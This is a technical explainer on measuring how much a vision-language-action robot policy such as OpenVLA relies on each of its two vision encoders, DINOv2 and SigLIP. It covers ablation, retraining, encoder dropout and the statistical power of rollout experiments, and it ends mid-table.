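# Measuring how much a robot policy relies on each of its vision encoders

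## How two vision encoders feed one robot policy

A vision-language-action policy (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot in the bowl", and outputs robot actions. Developers usually build one by taking a vision-language model, which can already answer questions about pictures, and training it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. The policy's vision encoder divides each image into small squares called patches and produces a grid of feature vectors (lists of numbers), one per patch.

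Some policies have two vision encoders that read the same image, and they merge the encoders' features before passing them to the language model. Such a pair is called a fused backbone, and the features each encoder contributes are its stream. The best-known example is OpenVLA, an open-weight policy with 7 billion parameters, presented in *OpenVLA* (2024), which uses DINOv2 and SigLIP. People usually expect DINOv2 to supply spatial detail and SigLIP to supply meaning, but they base this on the encoders' original training, which didn't involve robots, so it may not describe how a finished policy uses them. A trained policy's reliance on an encoder is how much its actions, or its success at tasks, change when someone alters that encoder's stream.

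### One image through OpenVLA

OpenVLA takes a single camera image of 224 × 224 pixels. Both of its encoders divide the image into patches 14 pixels wide, giving a 16 × 16 grid of 256 patches. The encoders are the ViT-Large version of DINOv2 and the So400M version of SigLIP, according to a configuration file for a fine-tuned copy of the model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

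The encoders need colour values on different scales, so the preprocessing code makes two copies of the picture and stacks them into one six-channel input, with three channels for DINOv2 followed by three for SigLIP. The implementation in vLLM, an open-source engine for running language models, documents this layout. Because each encoder has its own copy, an experimenter can edit the picture for one without changing the other's.

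Each encoder then produces its 256 vectors, and the code joins the two vectors for each patch end to end. For example, it joins the DINOv2 vector for the top-left patch to the SigLIP vector for the same patch. The result is still 256 vectors, but each is longer. A small network called the projector maps each long vector to the width that the language model takes as input. The sizes are as follows.

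| Stage | Output for one image |
|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 256 vectors of 1,024 numbers |
| SigLIP | 256 vectors of 1,152 numbers |
| Joined features | 256 vectors of 2,176 numbers |
| Projector, first layer | 256 vectors of 8,704 numbers |
| Projector, second and third layers | 256 vectors of 4,096 numbers |
| Llama 2 | 7 action tokens |

The SigLIP width is a subtraction: the code in vLLM sets the joined width at 2,176 and the width for DINOv2 alone at 1,024.

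*Prismatic VLMs* (Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the vision-language model that OpenVLA starts from, describes the projector as a two-layer network, and *OpenVLA* repeats the figure. However, the model code on Hugging Face builds three linear layers, with a nonlinear function (GELU) after each of the first two. It builds two layers only when the model has a single encoder, which may be where the description came from. Three is the number to use, since that is what the code runs.

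The same code takes each encoder's features from its second-to-last layer, so the last layers of DINOv2 and SigLIP have no influence on the robot. Anyone who examines final-layer features is looking at vectors that the policy never receives.

The 256 projected vectors enter Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, between the start-of-text marker and the instruction. Llama 2 then generates seven tokens one at a time: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for opening or closing it. Each token stands for one of 256 equal-width bins between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training actions. Using these percentiles prevents a few extreme recordings from widening the bins.

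### Why these two encoders

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained the *DINOv2* encoder on 142 million images and no text. The method uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's past weights. In one task, the two copies receive different crops of the same photograph, and the student learns to match the teacher's overall summary. In the other, the student receives an image with some patches blanked out and learns to match the teacher's output at those patches. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model this way, then trained smaller models, including ViT-Large, to reproduce its outputs.

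They argue against captions as a training signal because a caption only approximates what is in an image, so training on captions may never bring out pixel-level detail. One of their comparisons supports the idea that the masked-patch exercise matters for location. Without it, the score on a segmentation benchmark (labelling every pixel) fell from 47.1 to 44.2, while accuracy at naming the main object in a photograph fell by only half a point.

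SigLIP learned from captions. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, took images from the web together with their texts and trained an image encoder and a text encoder side by side. The image encoder gives one vector x for the whole picture, the text encoder gives one vector y for the whole text, and the training treats every combination of image and text in a batch as a yes-or-no question about whether the two belong together. For each combination the loss is

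−log σ( z · (t x·y + c) ),

where σ is the sigmoid function, z is +1 for a true pair and −1 for any other, and t and c are learned numbers. The loss acts on one vector per image. It puts no direct pressure on any single patch vector to record where the handle of a cup is, except so far as the text depends on it.

This led people to think that the two encoders do different jobs. Karamcheti and colleagues believe, following a hypothesis they credit to earlier work, that DINOv2 features capture low-level spatial properties that add to the higher-level "semantic" properties captured by encoders like SigLIP. Their experiments tested a narrower question, whether using both encoders improves benchmark scores. With both encoders frozen, a vision-language model using DINOv2 and SigLIP together did better across their benchmarks than one using a single encoder, with gains of 5 to 10% on locating objects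 and on a set of harder tests that includes counting and spatial relations. Combining DINOv2 with CLIP, an older image-text encoder, gave no significant gain overall and seemed to make the model worse at reading text in images.

Those results fit the hypothesis but are only a weak test of it. Karamcheti and colleagues did not try pairing SigLIP with a different kind of second encoder, such as the one they had in mind with a different patch size, and they note that their conclusion may extend beyond DINO-style encoders. The gain might therefore come from DINOv2's spatial detail or from having any second set of features. The results are also limited to answering questions about images.

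*OpenVLA* reports that a robot policy built on Prismatic beat one built on LLaVA, another vision-language model, by roughly 10 percentage points, and the team attributes the gain to the fused backbone. That explanation is a guess, because Prismatic and LLaVA differ in their training recipes and language models as well as in their encoders. The team also found that a version with SigLIP alone was still strong, and it leaves open which visual features suit a VLA best. OpenVLA's robot training updates the encoders' own weights, so pretraining determines only where each encoder starts.

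If, as hypothesized, DINOv2 carries position and SigLIP carries identity, then damaging the DINOv2 stream should make the gripper reach for the right object but miss, and damaging the SigLIP stream should make it reach accurately for the wrong object. A policy that fails in the same way under both kinds of damage would count against such a clear split.

### Where the streams meet

Take one patch, and write d for its DINOv2 vector and s for its SigLIP vector. The projector's first layer multiplies the joined vector by a weight matrix W with 8,704 rows and 2,176 columns, and adds a constant vector b. The first 1,024 columns of W only ever multiply entries of d, and the other 1,152 only ever multiply entries of s. Calling these two blocks W_D and W_S gives

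W [d ; s] + b = W_D d + W_S s + b.

This follows from how matrix multiplication works, so it holds for any weights. It also holds after fine-tuning, including the common low-rank kind (LoRA), which adds a correction to W that splits into the same two blocks of columns.

Three facts about OpenVLA make the identity useful to an experimenter who wants to alter one stream and know exactly what has changed. The encoders exchange nothing before this point, so the SigLIP half of the vector contains no information from DINOv2. The image reaches the language model only through the projector. Replacing d with another vector d′ shifts the layer's output by exactly W_D (d′ − d), whatever the value of s.

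The first GELU follows this layer, and after it the two encoders' contributions can no longer be cleanly separated. GELU passes large positive numbers through almost unchanged and reduces negative ones to nearly zero. Suppose DINOv2 contributes +2 to one of the 8,704 units and the constant is zero. If SigLIP contributes +3, the unit's output is about 5.0 with DINOv2 and 3.0 without it, a difference of 2. If SigLIP contributes −3, the output is about −0.16 with DINOv2 and roughly zero without it. DINOv2's contribution changes the output more than ten times as much in the first case as in the second, although only SigLIP's contribution differs. From this point on, the architecture doesn't determine a single value for DINOv2's share, so measuring it requires choosing a rule for dividing up the joint effect.

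The size of W_D d also does not show how much the policy relies on d. Two more projector layers and all of Llama 2 lie between this sum and the action, and they may cancel a large contribution or amplify a small one. Even a very slight shift in the first layer could therefore make the gripper close early.

### What OpenVLA-OFT changes

Much of the later work uses OpenVLA-OFT, a modified version of the policy. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) developed it in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* while looking for a better way to adapt OpenVLA to new robots. OFT stands for "optimized fine-tuning". It raised the average success rate on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, from 76.5% to 97.1%. OpenVLA-OFT keeps the two encoders and the projector but changes several things around them.

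OpenVLA-OFT accepts images from more than one camera. Each view goes through the same two encoders and projector and yields 256 vectors. A multi-image version of Hugging Face's *modeling_prismatic.py* joins the two encoders' features within each image and then places the images one after another in the sequence. With three cameras, "the DINOv2 stream" means 768 vectors, and anyone who silences DINOv2 in an experiment has to specify whether they do so for every camera or only for some, such as the one on the wrist. The policy can also receive the robot's joint angles and gripper state as one additional input vector. This vector provides information about position without using either encoder, so a policy that receives it might rely less on vision for the same task.

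The way the policy produces actions also changes. The original model needs seven passes through Llama 2 for a single step. Kim and colleagues feed in empty placeholders and have the network fill all of them at once, so it takes little compute to predict a "chunk" of future steps (eight on LIBERO, 25 on their real robot). In the recommended version, a small output network produces continuous numbers instead of bins, and training minimises the absolute difference from the demonstrator's actions. This affects how to interpret a test of reliance. With bins, a disturbance can shift the probabilities the model assigns without changing which bin is most likely, so the measured change in action is zero. With continuous outputs, almost any disturbance changes the action at least slightly.

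The change with the most bearing on the meaning of a stream belongs to a further variant, OFT+. Kim and colleagues found that on ALOHA, a real robot with two arms, their policies could latch onto accidental patterns in the camera images and neglect the instruction. Their remedy was feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM). The method averages the embeddings of the instruction's words, computes two vectors γ and β from the average, and adjusts the visual features F by

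F̂ = (1 + γ) ⊙ F + β,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Each entry of γ and β acts on the same feature in all patches. Kim and colleagues apply this in each vision transformer block, between the attention and feedforward steps, with separate γ and β for every block. On a plain reading that includes the blocks of both encoders.

In OFT+, d and s therefore each depend on both the image and the instruction, even though DINOv2 was pretrained without text. The additive identity still holds at the projector. Silencing one stream removes some information about the instruction as well as the image, although Llama 2 still receives the instruction as text. Features taken from another episode also carry information about that episode's instruction unless the experimenter recomputes them with the current one. Kim and colleagues used FiLM only in the ALOHA experiments, so their LIBERO policies do not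 have this complication.

### Four questions about one stream

"Does the policy need DINOv2?" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one often gets quoted as evidence for another.

- What information does the stream contain? One can train a small readout network on the stream's features and see whether it recovers, for instance, the position of a mug. The answer describes the encoder and would be the same if the policy ignored that encoder completely.
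- Does this policy use it? Here one alters the stream inside the trained policy, leaves all the weights alone and records what happens to the actions. This is reliance in the strict sense.
- Would a policy trained without the stream do as well? Only a second training run can tell, because the remaining encoder, the projector and the language model all get a chance to adapt.
- Does the stream help in new conditions, such as unfamiliar lighting or objects? A policy can do equally well with and without it on familiar scenes and still differ here.

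Suppose both streams encode the mug's position, but the policy happened to learn to use DINOv2's version during training. A readout can recover the position from either stream. Silencing DINOv2 makes the policy fail, while silencing SigLIP barely affects it. Yet a policy trained on SigLIP alone picks up the mug just as reliably, because SigLIP's stream also contains the position. The first policy therefore relies heavily on DINOv2, even though the task doesn't require it.

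The choice of test scenes can also completely hide an encoder's role. With one object on the table, a policy doesn't need features that distinguish a carrot from a spoon. *OpenVLA* reports that policies built on two base models, LLaVA and IDEFICS-1, performed comparably with a single object in the scene, but that the LLaVA policy led by 35 points when the task was to pick the named object out of several. This comparison is between whole models, but a single encoder could show the same pattern, and a test on single-object scenes would then find almost no reliance on it.

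### Action error and rollout success

Experimenters score a change to a stream in two main ways. The easier one uses stored data and needs no running robot or simulator. Experimenters feed recorded images to the policy and compare the intact policy's prediction a, the prediction a′ with one stream altered, and the demonstrator's recorded action a*. The change in action is the average distance between a′ and a, while action error is the distance from a prediction to a*. The action can change without changing the error. For example, if the demonstrator moved straight ahead, the intact policy veers 1 mm left and the altered policy veers 1 mm right, the prediction has moved by 2 mm but the error is the same. The change in action measures reliance more directly, and action error shows whether the alteration made the policy worse at imitating the demonstrator.

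The score that takes more work to measure is the change in success rate over rollouts. A rollout is one full attempt at a task, in which every action changes the next camera image. This score measures what people care about, but it is noisy. With eighty rollouts per condition and a success rate near 70%, the standard error for each condition is about five percentage points, so a drop of five points is weak evidence of a real change.

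A made-up example shows how far the two scores can diverge. A gripper approaches a cup in 30 steps and can be 20 mm off and still grasp it. Let e be its sideways offset, δ the error the policy adds at each step, and k the fraction of the visible offset that the policy corrects per step:

e(next) = (1 − k) e + δ.

Policy A drifts 1 mm to the right at every step and corrects none of it (k = 0), so it arrives 30 mm off and misses the cup. Policy B makes a single error, a 40 mm lurch early on, and corrects half of any observed offset at each step (k = 0.5). Six steps after the lurch, it is within 1 mm of the correct path, and it grasps the cup. On stored data, A's average error is 1 mm and B's is 1.3 mm, so A scores better even though it fails the task. B would also have failed, with the same average error, if its lurch had come on the step where the gripper closes.

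k can't be estimated from the stored data, because demonstrations mostly show a robot that is on course, with hardly any offset to correct. This is a serious gap in a test of encoders, since one encoder's stream might help the policy detect that it has drifted. Damaging that stream would then barely affect results on recorded images but would ruin rollouts. *OpenVLA* reports this kind of recovery, though only as a qualitative observation: its policy regrasped objects it had first held insecurely. OpenVLA-OFT has fewer chances to recover on LIBERO, because it executes all eight steps of a chunk before it takes in a new image.

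When the OpenVLA team stored the policy's weights at 8 bits instead of the usual 16, success on eight real-robot tasks fell from 71.3% to 58.1%, even though the accuracy of predicted tokens on stored training data stayed comparable. At 4 bits success was 71.9%, so lower precision can't be the whole explanation. The team attributes the drop to speed, because the 8-bit version managed only 1.2 actions per second on their hardware, in a setup designed for five, while the 4-bit version managed three. This evidence is limited, since the drop is a little under two standard errors and the model was the SigLIP-only version. The warning about method still applies to a fused backbone, because deleting an encoder makes a policy faster, and on a real robot speed alone can change the success rate. It is safer to keep running the encoder and discard its output, so that the timing stays the same.

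## Training a policy with an encoder removed, replaced or randomly dropped

One way to test whether a robot policy needs DINOv2 is to train another policy without it and compare their success rates. As in the mug example, the result shows whether the tasks require DINOv2, but the original policy may rely on it heavily even if the tasks don't require it.

The same limit applies when researchers replace an encoder, or randomly blank encoders during training. All of these procedures produce new weights, so they measure what a policy could do with a given set of encoders rather than how an existing policy uses its own.

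### OpenVLA with and without DINOv2

An appendix to *OpenVLA* compares a policy that has both encoders with one that has only SigLIP. The team trained both policies only on BridgeData V2, a set of WidowX robot arm demonstrations that makes up a small part of the Open X-Embodiment data used to train the released model. They ran each policy ten times on each of eight real-robot tasks and gave half credit for some partial successes.

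| Task | Both encoders | SigLIP only |
|---|---|---|
| Put eggplant into pot (easy version) | 8 | 8 |
| Put eggplant into pot | 2 | 3 |
| Put cup from counter into sink | 4 | 2 |
| Lift eggplant | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Put carrot on plate | 4 | 1 |
| Lift AAA battery | 2 | 2 |
| Take purple grapes out of pot | 3 | 3 |
| Put eggplant or red bottle into pot, as instructed | 8 | 7 |
| Success rate | 45.6 ± 5.6% | 40.6 ± 5.5% |

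The policy with both encoders did better with the carrot and the cup, while the SigLIP-only policy did slightly better on two of the eggplant tasks. The team concludes that adding DINOv2 improves performance, and that its low-level spatial features seem to help generalization "in only some cases". They also note that the effect is small compared with that of the training data, since dropping the other Open X-Embodiment datasets lowered performance by 30 points.

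The results across tasks don't clearly match the idea that DINOv2 supplies spatial precision. A battery is small and should be hard to grasp without precise vision, yet the two policies each lifted it twice in ten attempts. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because a policy that succeeds twice in ten has little room to get worse.

The team describes the missing encoder as the only difference between the two policies, but if they used the released model code, the SigLIP-only policy also had two projector layers instead of three. Either way, its projector can't have started from the same weights, because it takes a shorter vector for each patch. These differences could account for some of the five points.

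The team did not train a policy with DINOv2 alone, so the experiment provides no evidence about how much SigLIP matters. A policy with only DINOv2 might have scored 45%, which would suggest that either encoder is enough for these tasks, or 5%, which would make SigLIP essential.

### What eighty rollouts can detect

The gap between the two policies is four successes in 80 attempts. The standard error of the difference combines the two reported standard errors:

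√(5.6² + 5.5²) ≈ 7.8 percentage points.

The five-point gap is about 0.6 standard errors. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10 points in favour of SigLIP alone to 20 points in favour of both encoders, so the data are compatible with DINOv2 hurting performance, making no difference or helping a lot.

Comparing the policies task by task gives a similar answer. The average difference is half a success per ten attempts, with a standard error of half a success. Even the carrot result is weak evidence. If both policies were equally good at that task, a split at least as uneven as four successes to one would occur about 30% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The carrot difference is also the largest of eight noisy differences, so it's likely to exaggerate the true effect.

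A standard formula gives the number of rollouts each policy would need for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% significance level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

With p₁ = 0.456 and p₂ = 0.406, n is roughly 1,500 rollouts per policy. With 80 rollouts per policy, the chance of detecting a true five-point difference is about 10%, and a difference must be about 22 points or more to have an 80% chance of being detected. The 30-point effect of the training data was large enough to detect.

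Running 3,000 rollouts would take a great deal of work on a real robot but is feasible in a simulator. *OpenVLA* used 500 rollouts per task suite with each of three random seeds on the simulated LIBERO benchmark, for a total of 1,500 per success rate and standard errors of around one point. A comparison of encoders on the same scale would have enough rollouts to detect a five-point gap.

Policies with the same design can differ because they were trained from different random seeds, and more rollouts would not remove this variation. The appendix reports one trained policy per design. Researchers would need to train each design several times to estimate the variation.

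### Training every combination

Geigle, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *One does not fit all!*, ran the fuller version of this experiment on models that answer questions about images or match images to captions, not on robot policies. They used three frozen vision encoders: an object detector, a convolutional network from CLIP and a vision transformer from CLIP. They trained a language-and-vision Transformer on top of each encoder alone, each pair and all three together, on six tasks with three seeds each.

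The best single encoder depended on the task. The object detector led on question answering, and the convolutional network led on the other four tasks. Adding encoders often helped, but using all three gave the best result on only one task. On MSCOCO, where the model has to match images and captions, the detector alone ranked the right match first 50.8% of the time and the vision transformer alone 46.3%. Together they reached 58.7%, about the same as the convolutional network alone (58.3%).

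The value of a second encoder in these experiments depended on the task and on which encoder the model already had, so it is risky to generalize from the single pair of policies in the OpenVLA appendix. Results also varied with the random seed. On MSCOCO, the standard deviation between runs of one design ranged from about two to seven points. If robot policies vary by a similar amount, a single training run per design can't establish a five-point difference, however many rollouts the experimenters perform.

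### A new encoder behind a frozen language model

Training the full OpenVLA model took 64 GPUs for 14 days, so few groups could repeat it for each candidate encoder. Zeng and She (*Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale*, 2026) tested a procedure they call grafting, which needs much less compute. They replaced the vision encoder in two released robot policies, SmolVLA (450 million parameters) and π0.5 (3.3 billion). Both policies have a single encoder, and Zeng and She did not try grafting on OpenVLA.

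The new encoder computes features from the image, and the code averages them down to the number of vectors that the policy's language model takes as input (64 for SmolVLA and 256 for π0.5). A normalization step and one linear layer then map these vectors to the right width. Zeng and She trained only this last stage, which has at most 1.6 million parameters, for 2,000 steps. They froze the new encoder, the language model and the network that produces the actions.

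They scored each combination by action error, the mean squared difference between predicted and recorded actions on LIBERO episodes held out from training. They tested four encoders on two task suites. The spatial suite moves the same objects to different positions, and the object suite keeps the layouts and changes the objects. As a control, they also trained the linear stage on entirely black images passed through SigLIP.

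| Policy and suite | SigLIP | DINOv2-small | FastViT | RepViT | Black images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, spatial | 0.0706 | 0.0734 | 0.0929 | 0.1557 | 0.0770 |
| SmolVLA, object | 0.0628 | 0.0675 | 0.0794 | 0.1351 | 0.0764 |
| π0.5, spatial | 0.0267 | 0.0256 | 0.0283 | 0.0459 | 0.0414 |
| π0.5, object | 0.0215 | 0.0217 | 0.0221 | 0.0357 | 0.0410 |

Lower numbers are better. The encoder columns are averages over two or three seeds, while the control column comes from a single seed. SigLIP led on both SmolVLA suites. DINOv2 led by about 4% on the π0.5 spatial suite, though the two encoders nearly tied on one of the three seeds. On the π0.5 object suite, SigLIP and DINOv2 were nearly equal on average, and which one did better depended on the seed.

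DINOv2's 4% lead on the spatial suite may have little to do with how well it captures the position of objects. In another control, Zeng and She randomly rearranged the pixels of every image, which keeps the colours but destroys the layout, and trained the SigLIP version on the results. Its error on the π0.5 spatial suite rose by only 3.9%, so most of the benefit of vision there seems to have come from something as crude as overall colour. The encoders also differ in size, with 93 million parameters for SigLIP in this experiment and 22 million for DINOv2-small.

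Another problem is that the method of attaching a new encoder affected the results more than the choice between SigLIP and DINOv2 did. Zeng and She passed the features of each policy's own encoder through the same averaging and linear stage used for the new encoders. Compared with the encoder's normal connection, this raised error by 56% and 45% on the two SmolVLA suites and lowered it by 50% and 52% on the two π0.5 suites. The improvement from the best new encoder on π0.5, which had an error more than 40% below that of the unmodified policy, therefore can't be credited to the encoder. Comparisons between encoders attached in the same way are safer, and these are the ones Zeng and She defend.

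The results with black images suggest caution even there. On SmolVLA, both FastViT and RepViT did worse than black images. A real photograph contains at least as much information about the scene as a black image, so their scores must partly reflect how poorly a frozen language model uses unfamiliar features after a short period of training. An encoder could capture everything the robot needs and still rank low because one linear layer can't convert its features into a form the language model can use.

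Zeng and She did not report rollout success, because the released policies were trained on a different robot from the one in LIBERO and almost never succeeded there. Grafting is therefore useful for choosing candidates to test further. It does not test how much one encoder adds to another in a fused policy, or whether the combination helps the robot finish a task.

### When the encoder can learn too

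Grafting keeps the new encoder frozen, which may exaggerate the differences between encoders. Zeng and She checked this on a small scale by adding low-rank updates to SigLIP and FastViT, which let the encoders adapt. Error fell by 9% to 22% in all four combinations they tried. On the π0.5 spatial suite, the adapted SigLIP had a slightly lower error than the frozen DINOv2 with the same seed (0.0238 vs. 0.0243). Adapting SigLIP therefore reduced its error by more than the original gap between the two encoders, but this doesn't establish that SigLIP is better, because they did not adapt DINOv2.

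Sun, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies*, provide stronger evidence that adapting an encoder can matter more than which encoder is chosen. They built a policy from one vision encoder, one text encoder and an action network, then changed the vision encoder and retrained the policy without changing the design of the other parts. They evaluated each version on 18 simulated RoboCasa kitchen tasks, with 100 rollouts per task.

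| Vision encoder | Training | Success |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 ConvNeXt-B | Frozen | 32.6% |
| DINOv3 ConvNeXt-B | Fine-tuned | 55.6% |
| DINOv3 ViT-B/16 | Fine-tuned | 54.1% |
| SigLIP-So400M | Fine-tuned | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-VL's vision encoder | Fine-tuned | 51.8% |

DINOv3 is the successor to DINOv2, and SigLIP-So400M is the size of SigLIP that OpenVLA uses. Fine-tuning raised the ConvNeXt version's success rate by 23 points, and all the fine-tuned encoders were within four points of each other. With 1,800 rollouts per encoder, the standard error of each success rate is about 1.2 points, so the effect of fine-tuning is far too large to be explained by chance variation between rollouts. The differences between fine-tuned encoders are less certain because Sun and colleagues trained each version only once.

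The experiment included only one frozen encoder. Without fine-tuning, SigLIP might have lost more or less than 23 points, so the frozen encoders could have differed a lot. The results support the narrower claim that several strong encoders reach similar success once robot training can change them. The tasks also covered only skills that were in the demonstrations, so they couldn't show whether an encoder's original training matters more when the robot meets unfamiliar objects.

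The starting weights can still make a large difference. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) reports that a small vision transformer averaged 97.0% success on LIBERO when it started from DINOv2's weights and 78.1% when it started from random weights. A convolutional network (ResNet-34) did worse after ordinary pretraining on labelled photographs (74.5%) than from random weights (82.1%). On one suite, the pretrained convolutional network succeeded only 37% of the time, even though the experimenters could recover the correct task from its policy's features with perfect accuracy. The policy seems to have registered which task to do but lacked the visual detail to carry it out.

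These results are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues, whose encoders were all pretrained on very large image collections. Good pretraining helps, but after fine-tuning it may matter little which of several good encoders a policy started with. OpenVLA's robot training also updates its encoders, so a modest gap between its two versions is plausible. But the RoboCasa and LIBERO comparisons only swap one encoder for another, so they can't show what a second encoder adds to the first.

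### Blanking encoders at random during training

Encoder dropout trains a single policy to work with both encoders or with either one alone. It's a version of modality dropout, in which a network randomly loses one of its types of input during training. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (Shikada, Osamura and colleagues, 2026) cites two early examples: ModDrop, a 2016 method by Neverova and colleagues for recognizing gestures, and a 2017 paper by Liu and colleagues on navigation with several sensors.

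For an OpenVLA-style policy, the procedure could go as follows.

1. Choose what a missing stream looks like. The simplest choice is zeros for all 256 patches, from every camera.
2. Choose a rate p. For each training example, blank DINOv2 with probability p, blank SigLIP with probability p and keep both the rest of the time.
3. Train the policy to reproduce the demonstrator's actions, whichever streams are present.
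4. Run rollouts with both encoders, with DINOv2 alone and with SigLIP alone, using the same starting scenes.
5. Train a second policy for the same number of steps without dropout and compare it with the first when both streams are present. The difference is the cost of dropout.

The projector's first layer shows what this does to learning. It adds W_D d from DINOv2 to W_S s from SigLIP and a constant b, so blanking DINOv2 (d = 0) leaves only W_S s + b. If g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient for DINOv2's block of weights is

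∂L/∂W_D = g dᵀ,

which is zero when d is zero. That example therefore teaches the policy nothing about how to use DINOv2. It trains SigLIP's weights and the later layers to produce the right action without it.

A policy trained without encoder dropout has never had to act on W_S s + b alone. If an experimenter sets DINOv2's features to zero in such a policy and the robot fails, the policy may have needed information from DINOv2, or the zeros may have given the later layers an input unlike anything in training. Dropout training makes this test fairer because the policy has already seen many examples with each stream blank, so an unfamiliar input is a much less likely cause of the failure.

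Testing every combination also prevents a misleading conclusion when the encoders provide overlapping information. Suppose a policy succeeds 80% of the time with both encoders, 76% with DINOv2 alone and 74% with SigLIP alone. Removing either one lowers success by at most six percentage points, so each looks unimportant, even though the policy may fail when both are removed. To test the policy fairly without either encoder, the experimenter would have to blank both streams in a few training examples too. The policy may still sometimes succeed without vision, since the instruction and the robot's joint angles can be enough for a rough guess at the motion.

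### What happened when researchers tried it

Geigle and colleagues come closest to this procedure, again with models that don't control robots. They first removed one encoder's features from their ordinary two-encoder models at test time. Removing the more important encoder reduced performance by 20 to 40% on question answering and reasoning. On the two tasks that match images with captions, it eliminated almost all correct first choices.

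Yet on those same two tasks, models trained with only one of the encoders made the right first choice between 46% and 67% of the time. The remaining encoder could therefore support the task, but the two-encoder model had not learned to do the task with it alone. Removing an encoder before training and removing it afterwards can thus give opposite impressions of the same encoder.

Geigle and colleagues then retrained the two-encoder models, dropping the first encoder, the second or neither with equal probability in each batch. The retrained models were more robust to losing an encoder. Performance with both encoders usually fell, by about two points or less on question answering and by up to eight on image-caption matching, where results also varied widely between seeds.

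No published robot policy with a fused backbone seems to apply dropout to each encoder separately. Shikada and colleagues come close with a policy for a two-armed robot that combines frozen DINOv3 and SigLIP2 encoders. But their dropout removes all vision together, the language, or the motor currents used to represent the robot's state, so it can't separate the contribution of DINOv3 from that of SigLIP2.

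Their results show that dropout can make a policy less successful on a real robot. With all inputs present, an ordinary policy completed 14 of 30 attempts, while a policy trained with a randomly chosen input dropped completed 4. Their method, which drops whichever input currently receives the most attention and adds a loss term that evens attention out, completed 15. When the robot lost all camera input in a random 10% of its action chunks, the ordinary policy fell to 2 successes and theirs stayed at 15. Because their method changes both the choice of input and the loss, it isn't clear which change avoided the drop in success seen with random dropout.

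### How often to blank a stream

If the drop probability p is too low, the policy rarely trains with an encoder missing and may still handle its absence badly. Raising p too far gives each encoder less training and the policy less practice at combining them. Both encoders are present in only a third of batches under the equal three-way choice that Geigle and colleagues used.

Related robot experiments suggest that the right drop rate is hard to guess. *SLA* (2026) reports the average success on 50 simulated tasks when the robot's own state, such as its joint positions, was hidden from the policy at different rates during training:

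| Share of training examples without robot state | Success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 38.1% |
| 25% | 79.2% |
| 50% | 53.9% |
| 75% | 61.9% |
| 100% | 56.7% |

With the best drop rate, the policy succeeded twice as often as the one that always had the robot's state. Even a policy that never had the state did better than the one that always had it, perhaps because the latter had been using the state as a shortcut and neglecting the images. The best drop rate for a vision encoder could be quite different, so an experimenter would have to try several and check that the conclusion about the encoders doesn't depend on the choice.

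Developers also drop whole cameras. *REKI* (2026) drops each camera at a rate of 0.15 in pretraining and 0.2 in fine-tuning, and always keeps at least one, a rule that could also be applied to encoders. *La-JEPA* (2026) trains with camera dropout too, and tests dropping the robot's own state at a rate of 0.1. These methods are meant to make a robot tolerate missing inputs. A camera feeds both encoders of a fused policy, so dropping it doesn't teach the policy to use one encoder without the other.

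A dropout schedule that suits a working robot may also be wrong for measuring its reliance on each encoder. *MV-UMI* (2025) lowers its dropout rate exponentially during training. Shikada and colleagues raise theirs to 0.6, then bring it back to zero over the last fifth of training so that the policy finishes training with all its inputs present. Vision's share of attention in their policy fell to 0.19 while dropout was active and rose to 0.37 once it stopped. In the version that dropped inputs at random, vision's share ended at 0.95. Attention is an imperfect guide to reliance, but the rise from 0.19 to 0.37 suggests that ending training without dropout can partly undo its effects. Keeping the rate constant to the end therefore seems better for a test of encoders.

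### A different policy from the original

Randomly dropping encoders during training encourages a policy to keep enough information in each stream to act without the other. A policy trained without dropout may rely entirely on whichever encoder was useful early in training. If an OpenVLA trained with encoder dropout still worked without DINOv2, this would show that SigLIP can support the tasks in this design, but the released OpenVLA might still fail without DINOv2.

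It isn't known how much dropout changes a fused policy's use of each encoder. Shikada and colleagues found large changes in attention shares, but those shares compare vision with other inputs rather than one encoder with another. Geigle and colleagues found no significant change in attention patterns after encoder dropout, even though their models had become more robust to losing an encoder. Either the models kept using the encoders in much the same way when both were present, or their use of the encoders changed in a way that attention patterns don't show.

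Briefly fine-tuning a copy of an existing policy with encoder dropout takes less compute, and the copy starts with the original's behavior. The experimenter can then compare the two policies' actions on the same images with both streams present. If the actions differ noticeably, the copy is a poor substitute for the original. Matching actions make it a more credible substitute, but two policies can produce the same actions while relying on different encoders, so the experimenter still needs to test the original policy itself.

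## Zeroing or averaging out one stream in a trained policy

An experimenter can measure how much a trained policy relies on DINOv2 by replacing DINOv2's features while the policy runs, without changing any weights, and counting how often the robot still succeeds. Choosing the replacement is the hard part, because some replacements make the robot fail even when the policy could have done the task without DINOv2.

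### How to silence a stream

In OpenVLA, the place to intervene is just before the projector, where the first 1,024 entries of each joined vector still come from DINOv2 and the rest from SigLIP.

1. Choose a reference value, meaning whatever will replace the stream's real features. If it is an average, compute it with the policy's own fine-tuned encoder.
2. At every step of a rollout, run both encoders as usual and then overwrite one encoder's entries with the reference value. If the policy has several cameras, do this for all of them.
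3. Pass the result through the projector and the language model, and have the robot carry out the action.
4. Run rollouts from the same starting scenes with both streams intact, with DINOv2 silenced, with SigLIP silenced and with both silenced.

A useful first check is to overwrite the stream with its own unchanged features. The actions should stay exactly the same, and if they don't, the code has a bug. Feeding DINOv2 a black picture is a different test from zeroing its stream, because the encoder still produces nonzero features.

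### Choosing a reference value

Most ideas about reference values come from research on language models, where experimenters disable small parts of a network to find out what those parts do. The main options also apply to a vision stream.

| Reference value | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Everything, including the stream's usual average | Nothing |
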